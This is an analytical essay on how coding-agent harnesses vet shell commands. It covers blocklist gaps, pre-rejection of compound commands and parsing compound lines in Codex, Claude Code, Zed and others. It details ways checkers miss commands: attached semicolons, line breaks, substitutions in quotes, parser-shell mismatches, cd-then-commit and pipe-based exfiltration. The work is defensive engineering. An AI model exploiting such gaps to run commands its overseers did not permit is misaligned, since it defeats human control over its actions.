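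Chen and Lin rejected the explanation that blocklist authors miss hidden abilities, based on community-written help pages that show the most common uses of each command. If that explanation were right, most gaps should involve abilities that these pages leave out. Instead, 40.1% of the commands whose page mentioned an operation were gaps for it, compared with 5.7% of the others. But a command whose help page mentions deletion is also far more likely to be able to delete, so a fairer test would compare only commands that have the ability. The result does establish that many of the missing commands are openly documented, so a patient author could find them.

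Blocklists from well-resourced developers have gaps too. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules that appear on a built-in list of overly broad ones. Chen and Lin report that this list omitted a standard Linux program that can run other code, and they notified Anthropic. Projects with more than a thousand stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) sometimes did better than the rest, but the audit included only 11 of them, so a single list changes their rate by nine percentage points or more.

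### What the audit counts as a failure

Chen and Lin didn't know what the rule writers intended, so they inferred it from the rules. They reason that a writer who wants to block an operation will surely deny at least one command for it, and that writers keep their lists short to avoid interfering with normal work. They accept that they would need interviews to be certain.

The audit can make a list look worse than it is by assuming that the developer meant to block more than they did. A developer who denies `rm -rf *` may only want to prevent the loss of a whole folder, yet the audit treats the rule as an attempt to stop the deletion of any file. Chen and Lin also treat a ban on running code as a ban on the file operations that code could perform, but someone who forbids a programming language may not have objected to the agent creating files in some other way. The size and frequency of this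 error are unknown.

The audit counts a list as failed if it has a single omission. That standard is reasonable for the situation Chen and Lin have in mind, where an attacker knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. It is much too strict when the agent makes an honest mistake, because a missing command then matters only if the agent happens to choose it, yet the audit gives an obscure program the same weight as one that agents use every day.

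Chen and Lin call their rates a lower bound because their search probably missed some of the commands that can do each operation. They also left out effects on the network, so the audit doesn't cover the rule against `git push` in the repair job or any rule meant to stop an agent from sending private files elsewhere.

In the agents studied, an unlisted command normally goes to a person or a model judge, so a gap in the blocklist does not mean that the command would have run. Chen and Lin give this check little weight because users accept 93% of approval prompts. The repositories contain only the project's own rules, and an administrator's settings or a sandbox may cover some of what the project's list omits.

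### Upkeep

An allowlist grows as the work requires more commands. The one in the repair job, for example, soon needed a rule for `python -m pytest`. The developer can save such a rule from the prompt, but Anthropic offers that option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would permit. This makes it harder to save a broad rule by accident.

The length of a complete blocklist depends on the computer. Installing a package can add new commands, and an update can give an old program a new option that writes to files. The developer sees no prompt when this happens. Chen and Lin's definition reflects this by treating an operation as fully blocked only on a particular machine. A list that was complete on their Debian system could have gaps on a colleague's laptop.

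Allowlists need another kind of maintenance that is easy to neglect. A rule saved for a single job stays in force for later sessions in that repository, and no prompt appears when it stops being useful. Claude Code has a dialog that lists every rule with the file it comes from, but someone has to open it and delete the old ones. A user can at least find a forgotten allow rule in that dialog, but the commands missing from a blocklist aren't written down anywhere.

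The 217 deny rules and the three allow rules shouldn't be compared too closely by number, because they don't provide the same protection. The deny rules are supposed to ban an effect completely, while the allowlist only limits which programs the agent can start directly. One of the three allow rules permits `pytest`, and the tests it runs can perform all seven operations in the audit.

Sharing a blocklist can reduce the work. The bash tool in ToolRegistry Hub, an open-source package of tools for agents, has a fixed list of the patterns that a survey of six coding agents found were most commonly blocked. Users can't switch it off, and the documentation calls it a "safety floor". Each new project benefits from other people's experience, but the list also has the bias that MITRE warns about, because the most commonly blocked commands are the best-known ones.

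### Protection against common accidents

Still, when an agent makes a mistake, it is most likely to use one of the best-known commands. The first example rule in Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for Google's terminal agent, blocks commands that begin with `rm -rf`, the usual way to delete a whole folder. Adding this rule takes a minute and could prevent the loss of a week's work.

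Putting a destructive command on the blocklist also prevents a tired developer from approving it by mistake. This is most useful for effects that nobody can undo, provided that the job doesn't normally need the command.

In the repair job, `git reset --hard` and `git clean -f` are good candidates for such rules. The first throws away uncommitted changes, the second deletes files that git doesn't track, and neither is necessary for fixing a test. Denying them would stop two familiar ways of losing the developer's work, though other programs on the machine could still destroy it. The agent may sometimes have a good reason to delete a branch it created itself, so an ask rule suits branch deletion better than a deny rule.

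It is unclear how many accidents such a short list would prevent, because Chen and Lin counted what commands could do and did not measure how often agents propose them by mistake. A team could start to find out by logging every refusal, in line with MITRE's advice to use these lists for detection. The team could then see which rules ever match a real mistake, and would soon notice a pattern like `format`, which mostly blocks people reading their project's history.

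## Why do some systems reject every compound command?

An allowlist that checks only the start of a line can approve commands that aren't on the list. Suppose it permits `pwd`, which prints the current folder's name, but not `ls`, which lists the folder's contents. If the agent proposes `pwd; ls`, the check finds `pwd` and approves the line, and bash runs both commands. In this example the second command only lists a folder, but it could have been any program on the machine.

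Wildcard rules can have the same fault. If a harness compares the whole line with a pattern as plain text, an asterisk after `git log` also matches a semicolon and whatever follows it. Blocklists have a similar problem. PraisonAI's *command aware permissions*, a documentation page for a Python agent package, gives four sample lines that the package's deny rules now block. An earlier version blocked only one, missing a forbidden command after a semicolon, another inside a substitution, and a redirection into a protected file.

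The simplest fix is pre-rejection, in which the harness rejects any line that contains a shell operator without first checking the commands the operator joins. The harness would reject `pwd; ls` even if both programs were on the allowlist. The agent can still run them in two separate calls, and the harness checks each one. The main alternative is to split the line and check every part, which requires the harness to parse much more of bash's grammar.

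### Anthropic's sample validator

Anthropic's guide to its bash tool includes a short Python function that combines an allowlist with pre-rejection. The allowlist has nine programs, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, and a second set has eight operators. The function uses shlex, a Python module that splits shell-like text into words, called tokens. The table goes through the function in order.

| Code | Effect |
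|---|---|
| `tokens = shlex.split(command)` | Splits the command into tokens |
| `except ValueError` | Refuses text that shlex can't split, such as an unclosed quotation |
| `if not tokens` | Refuses an empty command |
| `executable = tokens[0]` | Takes the first token as the program's name |
| `if executable not in ALLOWED_COMMANDS` | Refuses any program outside the nine |
| `for token in tokens[1:]` | Goes through the remaining tokens one at a time |
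| `token in SHELL_OPERATORS` | Refuses the line if a token is exactly one of the eight operators |
| ``token.startswith(("$", "`"))`` | Refuses the line if a token begins with a dollar sign or a backquote, which can both start a substitution |
| `return True, None` | Accepts the command if nothing above refused it |

The function accepts `ls docs` and refuses `ls docs | wc -l`. Each refusal message names the program or operator that caused it, so the model can correct its next call. The nine programs include `find`, and the function doesn't check for `find` options that delete files or start other programs.

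The function would refuse every line in the guide's list of common uses. Eight of the nine lines contain `&&` or a pipe, and the ninth uses `tar`, which isn't on the allowlist. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict and tells developers to decide which commands and operators to allow.

In an earlier 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic described the same code as "a first line of defense". The current version calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and recommends running the whole session in a container or virtual machine. The newer description is more accurate, because the function misses several ordinary kinds of compound command.

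### Where the sample and bash disagree

The function checks the tokens that shlex produces, but bash receives the original text and splits it by its own rules. Whenever the two results differ, the function approves or rejects something other than what bash would run.

The sample function most often misses operators that have no spaces around them. It looks for a token that is only a semicolon, but the documentation for Python's *shlex* module has an example in which `b;` stays a single token. Programmers normally write a semicolon directly after the preceding word, so an agent can get past the check without trying to. The function does refuse `pwd; ls`, but only because the first token is `pwd;` and no program of that name is on the allowlist. It would miss a semicolon directly after an argument. It also misses a redirection attached to a file name and a few operators that aren't in its set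 of eight.

The sample doesn't handle line breaks either. Bash ends a command at a line break, as it does at a semicolon, and GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* lists line breaks among the places where a checker has to split a command. Shlex treats line breaks as whitespace, so the words on a second line look like more arguments to the first program.

The check for substitution covers only the beginning of a token, so it misses a substitution later in a word or in the middle of a double-quoted string, even though bash still runs it. It also rejects harmless variables such as `$HOME`, because they begin with a dollar sign too.

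Quotation marks can cause the opposite error, making the function refuse a harmless command. Shlex removes them, so the quoted bar in `grep "|" table.md`, which searches a file for vertical bars, becomes the same token as a real pipe. If git were on the allowlist, the function would correctly accept a commit with the message "Fix rounding; add a test", because that semicolon is part of a longer token.

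Shlex has an option, `punctuation_chars`, that separates operators from the words next to them. With this option, the function should refuse every token made only of operator characters, not just the eight in its set. It then catches attached operators, but it still misses line breaks, which shlex treats as whitespace, and substitutions inside double quotation marks, which stay within their tokens. According to Python's documentation, the result is still not a full shell parser.

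It is simpler to examine the original text before shlex changes it:

```python
OPERATOR_CHARACTERS = set(";&|<>()$`\n")

def may_be_compound(command):
    return any(c in OPERATOR_CHARACTERS for c in command)
```

The harness would refuse any command for which this function returns `True` and check the program's name in the rest as before. Bash needs at least one of these characters to join a second command to a line or nest one inside it, so the test covers attached operators, line breaks and substitution. But because it ignores quotation marks, it refuses more harmless commands than the sample does.

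A list of forbidden characters can also have gaps. JetBrains documents sample allowlist patterns for its coding agent Junie, each written to reject compound commands. The pattern for `git cat-file`, which prints stored git data, rejects arguments that contain spaces, semicolons, pipes or several other characters. It doesn't exclude the backquote, so a developer who copies the pattern should add the backquote to the excluded characters. As with commands, it is safer to list what is permitted, which for file names could be letters, digits and the few marks that occur in paths. JetBrains says the command-line version of Junie instead checks each part of a compound command.

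### Starting a program without a shell

A harness can avoid most of these problems by not using a shell to run the command. It splits the text once, checks the resulting argument list and has the operating system start the program with that same list. Operators are then ordinary characters. If an agent proposes `ls ; pwd`, `ls` looks for files named `;` and `pwd` and reports that neither exists.

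OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely*, a security guideline for Python programmers, shows the difference with a function that tests the connection to a server. The unsafe version sends a shell a line of text containing the server's name, so whoever supplies the name can add a second command. The corrected version turns the shell off and passes the program `ping` and its arguments as a list, so the name remains one argument whatever characters it contains.

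The main advantage for an agent's harness is that the check and the operating system use the same list of arguments. Shlex may still split a line differently from bash, but the result will be a strange argument or an error message, not an unchecked second program.

Anthropic recommended this method in the earlier version of its guide, with approved commands run using `shell=False` and the tokens from shlex. The current version leaves it out. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but the advice never suited a tool that keeps one bash session open. The harness writes each command into that session as text for bash to interpret, so it can't supply an argument list instead. It could start the program outside the session, but the program would then miss any change of folder or settings made in the session. `cd` wouldn't work at all, because it is part of bash, and a separate process can't change bash's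 current folder.

A developer can give up the open session and have the harness record the current folder and settings, then pass them to each new program. Alternatively, the harness can keep the session open, check the tokens, quote each one with `shlex.join`, and send the result to bash. Bash should then treat every operator as plain text, while `cd` still works. Python guarantees this quoting only for shells that follow the Unix standard, so it may be unsafe on Windows.

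Both methods also disable the shell features that agents use constantly. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a tool description for the model, which states that commands run through a shell so that pipes, redirections and built-in commands work. Wildcards depend on the shell too. The first example in Anthropic's guide is `ls *.py`, and without a shell, `ls` would look for a file named `*.py`.

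The table compares the three methods on harmless commands, all of which use programs from Anthropic's allowlist.

| Command | Anthropic's sample | Check of every character | No shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep "R&D" budget.csv` | Accepts | Refuses | Works |
| `grep "\|" table.md` | Refuses | Refuses | Works |
| `grep '$total' invoice.sh` | Refuses | Refuses | Works |
| `ls *.py` | Accepts | Accepts | Finds nothing |

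Other text-based checks have refused quoted text by mistake. According to a comment in *bash safety.rs*, a source file that determines which of an agent's commands need approval, an older version flagged `grep "cargo publish" .`, which only searches for the phrase "cargo publish". Run as a command, that phrase would upload a package.

### What the restriction gains

Rejecting every compound command means that each decision concerns one command. A person reading an approval prompt doesn't have to notice a second command at the end of a long line, and a log records separately what the harness allowed and what happened. The check can also be very short, because it only has to recognise that a line may contain an operator, not work out what the operator does.

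Rejecting compound commands also makes exit statuses clearer. By default, bash reports only the status of the last command in a pipeline. To see only the end of a long test report, an agent might propose `pytest | tail -20 && git commit -m "Fix rounding"`. If the tests fail, `tail` still succeeds, so bash makes the commit. When `pytest` runs alone, the harness receives its failing exit status.

theagenticguy's *Shell Tool*, the documentation for an agent that analyses code, describes a strict version. The tool rejects chaining, pipes, substitution and output redirection before it parses the command. It then runs the approved command through a shell with the agent's full permissions, and its documentation calls the validation "the security boundary". That is a lot to ask of the validation, because the allowlist includes Python and Node, which can run the agent's own code without a single shell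 operator in the command.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI models, lets developers write approvers, functions that accept a proposed tool call, reject it or pass it to another approver. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* includes an example, `bash_allowlist`, with settings for permitted commands, sudo and command-specific rules. The page omits the code that makes the decision, so it doesn't show whether the approver rejects shell characters. Asteroid's *Getting Started with Inspect AI* describes another bash approver for the framework that checks commands, arguments and sudo, but the article doesn't mention shell operators either.

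### The repair job, one command at a time

In the repair job, the agent edits files with a separate tool, so pre-rejection affects only its shell calls. The table shows a plausible set of calls with and without compound commands.

| Step | Compound commands allowed | Under pre-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| See the state of the repository | `git status && git log --oneline -5` | `git status`, then `git log --oneline -5` |
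| Find the rounding code | `grep -rn "round" src \| head -20` | `grep -rn "round" src` |
| Read the two files | `cat src/invoice.py; cat tests/test_invoice.py` | `cat src/invoice.py tests/test_invoice.py` |
| Test, stage and commit | `pytest && git add src/invoice.py && git commit -m "Fix rounding; add a test"` | `pytest`, then `git add src/invoice.py`, then `git commit` with the message |
| Shell calls | 4 | 7 |

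If the harness checks every character, it also rejects the semicolon in the commit message. The agent then has to reword the message and try again, bringing the total to eight calls. It may waste a few more before it learns the restriction, so the tool's description should specify one command per call.

More calls don't always mean more waiting for the model. According to Anthropic, Claude can return several tool calls in one response, and the harness runs them in order. The agent could ask for `git status` and `git log` together, and later for `git add` and `git commit`. It would then need five responses for the seven calls, compared with four for the compound version.

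The model shouldn't put `pytest` and the commit in the same response, though. In the compound line, `&&` prevents the commit if the tests fail. With separate calls, either the model has to receive the test result before sending the commit, or the harness has to stop after a failure. theagenticguy's tool accepts a list of commands, runs them in order and by default stops at the first one that fails. This keeps the most useful property of `&&` without allowing the operator itself.

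Pipelines are harder to replace. Without `head -20`, the search may return thousands of lines, and the model has to process all of them unless the harness shortens the output. Some jobs, such as counting how often each error occurs in a log, normally pass text through two or three programs. Saving the intermediate results to a file with redirection won't help, because the check rejects that too. The developer can write a small script for such a job and allow it with an exact rule. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the script, because the harness can't check which commands it runs.

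The loss is greater for an agent that has no separate editing tool. In one set-up in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the shell is the model's only way to read, search and edit the code. Such an agent often creates a file by redirecting text into it, so under pre-rejection it would need another way to write files.

### How often agents write compound commands

How much pre-rejection hinders an agent depends on how many of its commands contain operators. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting them. It tested two language models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on two sets of office tasks. One set of 174 tasks simulates a software company, and another of 480 covers banking, consulting and corporate law. When the agents had only a shell, 94.3% of their shell calls in the first set and 96.5% in the second were "composed".

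"Composed" is a broader term than "compound command". It covers calls that contain a pipe, a logical operator such as `&&`, a substitution or a loop, but also calls that only span several lines or redirect output in a non-trivial way. The median call in the software company contained four commands, so a large share of those calls must have been compound. The median in the second set was only 1.5. Agents there often used the shell to start one long program written in another language, and many of those calls may have run a single shell command.

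The broader count is more useful for judging pre-rejection, since a strict check also refuses line breaks and redirections. Such a check would have refused nearly every call in both sets. Mak and colleagues didn't test a shell without operators, so their results don't show how well the agents would have adapted to one. They found that agents with only a shell scored 4.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only specialised tools. Some of that advantage may come from combining commands.

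*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) suggests a much lower share for a simpler kind of work. Its agents inspected code repositories and sorted commits, reviews and whole projects into categories. One agent, based on Anthropic's Sonnet model, averaged 14.1 commands in 10.4 steps, with one shell call per step. If every step ran at least one command, at most about 36% of the steps could have been compound. The same calculation gives about 7% for an agent based on a Mistral model, which averaged 6.1 commands in 5.7 steps.

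Neither source gives an exact count of the lines that run more than one command, and they differ in their models, tasks and methods. A team considering pre-rejection can get a better figure from its own logs by running the check for a week without enforcing it and counting the lines it would have refused.

### A developer who gave up on narrow rules

Users may soon remove a restriction that interrupts too much of their work. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes writing more than 80 narrow allow rules for Claude Code, covering git, Python, search tools and much else, but still getting approval prompts for compound commands. One such command changed to a repository's folder, fetched the latest commits, printed part of the history and cut the output short with `head`. After a week of trying different patterns, the developer replaced all the rules with one that allows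 every shell command and three that block deleting the entire disk or home folder.

The developer says Claude Code compares the full line with the rules and doesn't check each command separately. That may not explain this example. The line changes folder and then uses git, and Claude Code asks about that combination because of git's hooks. If that was the reason here, more allow rules wouldn't have helped.

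Whatever caused the prompts, the new configuration gives up most of the protection. The developer argues that everything outside the three deny rules is recoverable, reviewable in git or confined to a development environment. But the configuration also permits deployments to production, and the developer relies on Claude not to deploy unless asked. In the repair job, the same settings would let the agent push to the team's server.

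This is one person's account, and it concerns prompts that a user can accept rather than outright refusals. Still, a team that uses pre-rejection should expect similar pressure and make it easy to run commands the permitted way, for example by letting the agent submit a list of separate commands in one call.

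## Can a compound command be split and checked safely?

Splitting lets an agent join commands while still having each one checked. The harness parses the line into its parts, checks each part against the rules as if the agent had proposed it alone, and combines the results into one decision. In the repair job, the agent could send `git status && git log --oneline -5` as a single call.

The method is common. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and listed "syntax-aware command permissioning" among the recurring design patterns. Products differ mainly in how much of bash's grammar they try to parse and what they do with the rest.

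### How the decisions combine

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to check an allow rule against only the start of the line, so a rule for `ls` also approved whatever came after it. Feldman describes the fix, made around the end of January 2026, in *Fix shell injection vulnerability in terminal tool permissions*. Since then, a compound command runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule. If any part matches a deny rule, Zed refuses the whole line. If no part is denied but one needs confirmation, Zed prompts the user.

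OpenAI states the rule more briefly for Codex, where the most restrictive result applies. A part that no rule matches gets the default decision, which counts like any other. The table shows this rule applied to the short Claude Code configuration for the repair job, which allows `pytest`, `git add` and `git commit` and denies `git push`.

| Proposed line | First part | Second part | Whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
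| `pytest && git add src/invoice.py` | Allow | Allow | Runs |
| `git add src/invoice.py && python -m pytest` | Allow | Ask (no rule matches) | Asks |
| `git add src/invoice.py && git push` | Allow | Refuse | Refused |

In the last row, the harness refuses the line before bash receives any of it, so the agent doesn't stage the file either. Running only the permitted part would be a mistake, because the parts can depend on each other. If a harness dropped `pytest` from `pytest && git commit -m "Fix rounding"`, the commit would no longer depend on the tests.

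The agent can stage the file in a new call if the refusal identifies which part of the command caused it. A Codex rule can include a justification, which Codex may show in the rejection message. OpenAI recommends suggesting an alternative in the justification. For the push rule, it could read "Commit the change and leave the push to the developer".

Every part of a compound command has to be checked, even one that bash might never run, such as a command after `||`, because the harness can't determine in advance whether the command before it will fail.

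Splitting also affects which rules a developer saves. If the developer approves `git status && npm test` in Claude Code and asks not to see the prompt again, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, since `git status` needed no approval. Unlike a rule for the whole line, this rule also works when `npm test` appears in other lines. Approving one compound command can save up to five rules, according to Anthropic, so the prompt is worth reading before choosing that option.

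### Codex splits only simple chains

When Codex runs a line through a shell, the argument list starts with `bash` and `-lc`, and the whole line follows as one argument. A rule for `["git", "add"]` can't match a list that starts with `bash`, so Codex has to inspect the line itself.

OpenAI's Codex splits a compound command only if it is a linear chain of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line contains redirections, substitutions, variables, wildcards or control flow such as `if` and `for`, Codex applies its rules to the `bash` command as a whole. Codex therefore treats `pytest && git add src/invoice.py` as two commands, but treats `pytest > results.txt && git add src/invoice.py` as one because it contains a redirection.

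Treating an unsplit script as one opaque command is cautious for allow rules, because the rules for `pytest` and `git add` don't match it and so can't approve something that Codex hasn't parsed. It is less cautious for deny rules. By OpenAI's description, a rule that forbids `git push` wouldn't match a push inside an opaque command either, which leaves that command to the default decision and the sandbox. An allow rule for `["bash", "-lc"]` would also be unsafe, because it would approve every script that Codex doesn't split.

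A small grammar is easier to get right, but it leads to more prompts. In *ParseGap*, a November preprint, Li (2026) gave the checkers of several coding agents matching rules and tested them on ordinary commands. Codex's checker would have prompted the user for 37 of 161 read-only commands (23%), and it let through 2 of 316 commands that were not read-only. The checkers that prompted for fewer than 4% of the read-only commands let through between 12 and 53 of the 316. The checkers differ in more than how they split lines, so these results don't isolate the effect of Codex's small grammar, but they give an idea of how many prompts a strict checker adds and how many mistakes it prevents.

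### Claude Code parses more of the line

Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&` (a pipe that also carries error messages), `&` and line breaks. Every part must match an allow rule or belong to the built-in read-only set. Under the configuration above, all four compound lines the agent might plausibly write in the repair job should run without a prompt.

Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside a substitution, a loop or a subshell (a group of commands in parentheses, which bash runs in a separate process). In Anthropic's example, an ask rule for `git clean` still causes a prompt, even in auto mode, when the command is nested in an argument of `echo`.

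Claude Code checks redirections separately from the command itself. With `pytest > results.txt`, the rule `Bash(pytest *)` allows the command but not writing to the file. Claude Code checks `results.txt` as if the agent were editing it with the file tool, so the developer's edit rules apply, along with limits on protected paths and on folders outside the project. It checks files read with `<` against the rules on reading. It also checks the files written by `tee`, which copies its input to a file and passes it on. Output sent to `/dev/null`, which discards it, needs no check. The check on input files arrived in version 2.1.257 and the one on `tee` in 2.1.269.

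If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the developer instead of treating the command as read-only. For example, it doesn't split `npm test &&`, which has nothing after the operator, so the rule `Bash(npm *)` doesn't approve it. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which are too long for it to parse. Agents that write long scripts directly into a shell command are the most likely to reach this limit.

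An allow rule is safe only if the harness has found every part of the line, since a missed part could do anything. When parsing fails, the harness should therefore suspend its allow rules. It should still apply its deny rules to whatever it can identify, because a deny rule is useful even if the harness has found only the part that matches.

### The products compared

The table adds four systems. Agentforce Vibes is a coding agent from Salesforce, and the Copilot SDK is a toolkit whose permission check uses the parser that GitHub specifies. Zed's *Tool Permissions* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* (for the code editor VS Code) don't list the command separators, so the table takes Zed's from the January change. Each date is when the description was current.

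| Product | As of | Where it splits | Redirections | If it can't parse the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | May 2026 | `&&`, `\|\|`, `;`, `\|`, in chains of plain words | Doesn't split the line | Treats the line as one command |
| Claude Code | October 2026 | `&&`, `\|\|`, `;`, `\|`, `\|&`, `&`, line breaks | Checks the file against the file rules | Asks |
| Agentforce Vibes | March 2026 | `;`, `&`, `&&`, `\|\|`, line breaks | Always asks, and does the same for pipes | Not stated |
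| Zed | January 2026 (shell list: July 2026) | `&&`, `\|\|`, `;`, `&`, `\|`, line breaks | Not stated | Suspends allow rules |
| Copilot SDK | July 2026 | `&&`, `\|\|`, `\|`, `;`, line breaks | Ignores them when they follow a command | Refuses, unless a rule matches the exact line |
| VS Code | November 2026 | Each subcommand (separators not listed) | Asks about writes it detects outside the project | Not stated |

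Agentforce is the strictest about pipes. It requires a person to approve pipes and redirections whatever the allowlist contains, because, Salesforce explains, they can change what a command does and could help send data out. In the repair job, the developer would see a prompt for `grep -rn "round" src | head -20`, even though the pipe only shortens a list of search results. Agentforce does recognize quotation marks, so it doesn't treat the semicolon in the commit message "Fix rounding; add a test" as a command separator. It still requires approval for a substitution inside double quotation marks.

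Zed's January change also restricted Nushell, Elvish and rc (a shell from the Plan 9 operating system), which its parser didn't support. In these shells, Zed hid the "always allow" option and refused commands if the user had already written allow patterns. By July, Zed listed all three as working with its permission patterns, so the restriction no longer applies, though it was a sensible rule for a shell that a parser can't handle.

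VS Code takes more risk here because it parses zsh and fish commands with the bash grammar. Microsoft warns that this can miss differences in syntax, and describes automatic approval in the terminal as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A rule set to `false` requires approval but doesn't block the command, so a developer who wants to forbid pushing needs another mechanism, such as a hook that can deny the call.

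The Copilot SDK's parser extracts only the names of programs and removes duplicates. It returns a single name, `git`, for `git add src/invoice.py && git push`. A harness that allows git by name would approve the line, and one that doesn't would normally refuse it. To allow staging and forbid pushing, a harness would also have to check each part's arguments.

The specification also treats everything inside a substitution as part of the surrounding command, so the nested program's name doesn't appear in the result. It doesn't include a single `&` among the separators. A harness that uses this parser should refuse commands that contain a substitution or a single `&`, or ask about them. GitHub says the parser's output must not count as proof that a command is safe.

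### When the parser and the shell disagree

A checker that splits a line has to find the same parts that the shell will run. This is hard partly because shells can parse the same line differently. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) notes that the parser of dash, the default `sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, doesn't support the test form `[[ ... ]]`. Between those brackets, bash treats `&&` as part of one test, while dash treats it as an operator between two commands. A harness should therefore specify the exact shell it starts and use a parser written for that shell.

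Some of bash can't be parsed from the text alone. *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016), a post from the developer of a shell called OSH, gives this example:

`array[X=b+2*3]=c`

The line stores `c` in an array, but its effect depends on the kind of array. If the array is indexed by number and `b` is 1, bash calculates 7, sets the variable `X` to 7 and stores `c` at position 7. If the array uses text keys, bash stores `c` under the key `X=b+2*3` and leaves `X` unchanged. Earlier code determines the kind of array, and that code could do anything, so no parser can always interpret the line correctly without running that code.

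According to the post, this is the only construct in bash that cannot be parsed in advance. OSH avoids the problem by requiring quotation marks around text keys, which makes the language slightly smaller. A command checker can go further and require approval for every line that assigns to an array, since an agent seldom needs one. Codex's restriction to plain words has much the same effect.

A checker must refuse any command it can't parse or ask the user to approve it. Claude Code, Zed and the Copilot SDK all follow this rule in some form, but it works only when the parser reports its failure. If the parser returns a plausible but wrong split without an error, the harness approves commands other than the ones the shell runs. Li compared the checkers of eight coding agents with bash and found that some parsed certain lines differently.

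Testing can reduce the risk. GitHub's specification requires at least 15 tests, including tests of unbalanced quotation marks, and recommends running the same examples through every implementation of the parser. Comparing the results reveals where two implementations differ, but not where they share a mistake about bash. Li's method is better suited to finding shared mistakes. It gives each line to the checker, runs the same line in bash inside an isolated container, and records which programs started and which files changed. A team could do the same with ordinary lines from its own logs.

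Five of the eight agents in Li's comparison use parsers built with tree-sitter, a parsing library. An error in the shared bash grammar can therefore affect several products at once, although a correction can also reach them all.

### Parsing the line once

The disagreement arises because two programs interpret the same text. Li's prototype remedy, ShellPlan, parses the line once into a plan, checks the plan, and has the operating system start the programs in it directly, so no shell receives the text. ShellPlan carries out `&&`, `||`, `;`, pipes and substitution itself, whereas simply running one program without a shell loses them.

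ShellPlan can still parse a command incorrectly and produce the wrong result, but it starts only programs it has checked. In one case Li reports, text sent through a pipe didn't reach a command nested in the next part, so the output lacked two words that bash would have printed. Such cases seem rare in ordinary work. ShellPlan's output matched bash's exactly for all 343 commands Li compared from recorded sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects.

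ShellPlan supports only part of bash. It would have required approval for 12 of 161 read-only commands, compared with 37 for Codex's checker. In tests without a person to approve anything, six large recent models completed all 36 standard development tasks both with and without ShellPlan. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks with it and 33 without it. Sixteen of those 40 tasks were deliberately written to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, but the smaller models also did worse on the standard tasks.

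Li also replayed twelve recorded sessions from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which all 345 shell commands began with `cd <project folder> &&`. ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`, so it approved none of the 108 read-only steps in those sessions. Pre-rejection would have refused all 345 commands because they contain `&&`. This pattern comes from a single agent, and a harness could make it unnecessary by adding a field for the working folder to the tool call.

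### Harmless parts, harmful combination

Even if a compound command is parsed perfectly, checking each part separately can approve a line that should be rejected, because the effect of one part can depend on another. In `cd ../billing && git commit -m "Update totals"`, moving to another project's folder is harmless by itself, and the allowlist permits commits. But git runs the hooks of the repository it is in, so `cd` determines which scripts the commit runs. The developer may know the hooks in the repair job's repository but not those in `billing`.

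This is why Claude Code asks about such lines, even if both parts are read-only. This check causes no prompt if `cd` leads to the session's current folder.

A change of folder also affects redirections. `cd reports && date > today.txt` writes `today.txt` in `reports`, not in the folder where the session started. Claude Code has to determine which file a command writes to before it can apply the file rules, and it asks the user when it can't.

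Changing a setting can affect the commands that follow. The variable `PATH` lists the folders where the shell looks for programs, so once a line has changed it, `ls` may start a different program from the one the developer intended. Anthropic includes `PATH` among the special variables that cause a prompt when a command sets them, even if everything else in the line is read-only.

Pipes carry data from one part of a command to the next. Suppose an allowlist permits `cat` and a small program that posts its input to the team's chat. Both are reasonable on their own, but joined by a pipe they can post a file of passwords. Agentforce prevents this by sending every command that contains a pipe to a person. A more selective harness could do this only when one of the parts can send data to another machine, though it would have to identify which programs can.

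Data from a pipe can also become arguments. The program `xargs` reads its input and adds it to the end of another command, as in `git ls-files | xargs grep round`, which searches every file that git tracks. Claude Code treats `xargs grep` as `grep` when `xargs` has no options. But the file names come from the first command's output, so they aren't in the text that the harness checks. Wildcards pose the same problem, and in both cases the precaution is to allow only programs whose options can't write files or start other programs.

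Sometimes the combination merely produces a wrong result. For example, `pytest | tail -20 && git commit -m "Fix rounding"` passes the all-parts rule because `tail` is read-only and the other two commands are on the allowlist, but it makes the commit even when the tests fail. With bash's `pipefail` option on, the pipeline fails if any command in it fails, which prevents the unwanted commit.

When git runs in a pipeline, ShellPlan does not allow any other part of that pipeline to redirect output to a file or run a program whose behaviour ShellPlan has no specification for. The parts of a pipeline run at the same time, so without this rule one of them could change git's configuration after the check had passed.

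Each of these precautions covers a combination that somebody recognised as dangerous. Together they form a blocklist of combinations, which will have gaps for the same reasons as a blocklist of commands.

Rejecting compound commands also fails to stop one command from changing the directory in which the next one runs. If the harness keeps one bash session open, the agent can send `cd ../billing` in one call and `git commit` in the next, and each passes as a single command. The harness can catch this only if it tracks the session's state.

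### When splitting is worth the effort

Pre-rejection needs only a few lines of Python to check for operator characters. Splitting compound commands takes more code. Zed's January change added 1,082 lines and removed 196 across nine files, including tests and package lists, even though it used an existing parser, brush-parser. Someone must also keep the parser up to date and test it against each shell that the product supports.

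That effort makes sense for a general coding agent, which may combine commands as often as the agents that Mak and colleagues studied. A strict check would have refused nearly all of those agents' shell calls.

Rejecting compound commands outright suits an agent with a narrow job, such as running the tests every night and reporting the result. It needs only a few commands, nobody is there to answer prompts, and the developer can put any combination of commands it needs into a script that the agent can't change. Outright rejection also suits a team that has no time to maintain a parser, especially if the agent has separate tools for searching and editing files.

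Codex's method is a good compromise for most other cases. All four compound lines in the repair job use only operators that Codex splits, so a small grammar can cover much of an agent's everyday work. I would also apply deny rules, as Claude Code does, to any command the parser can identify, even in a line that it won't approve.

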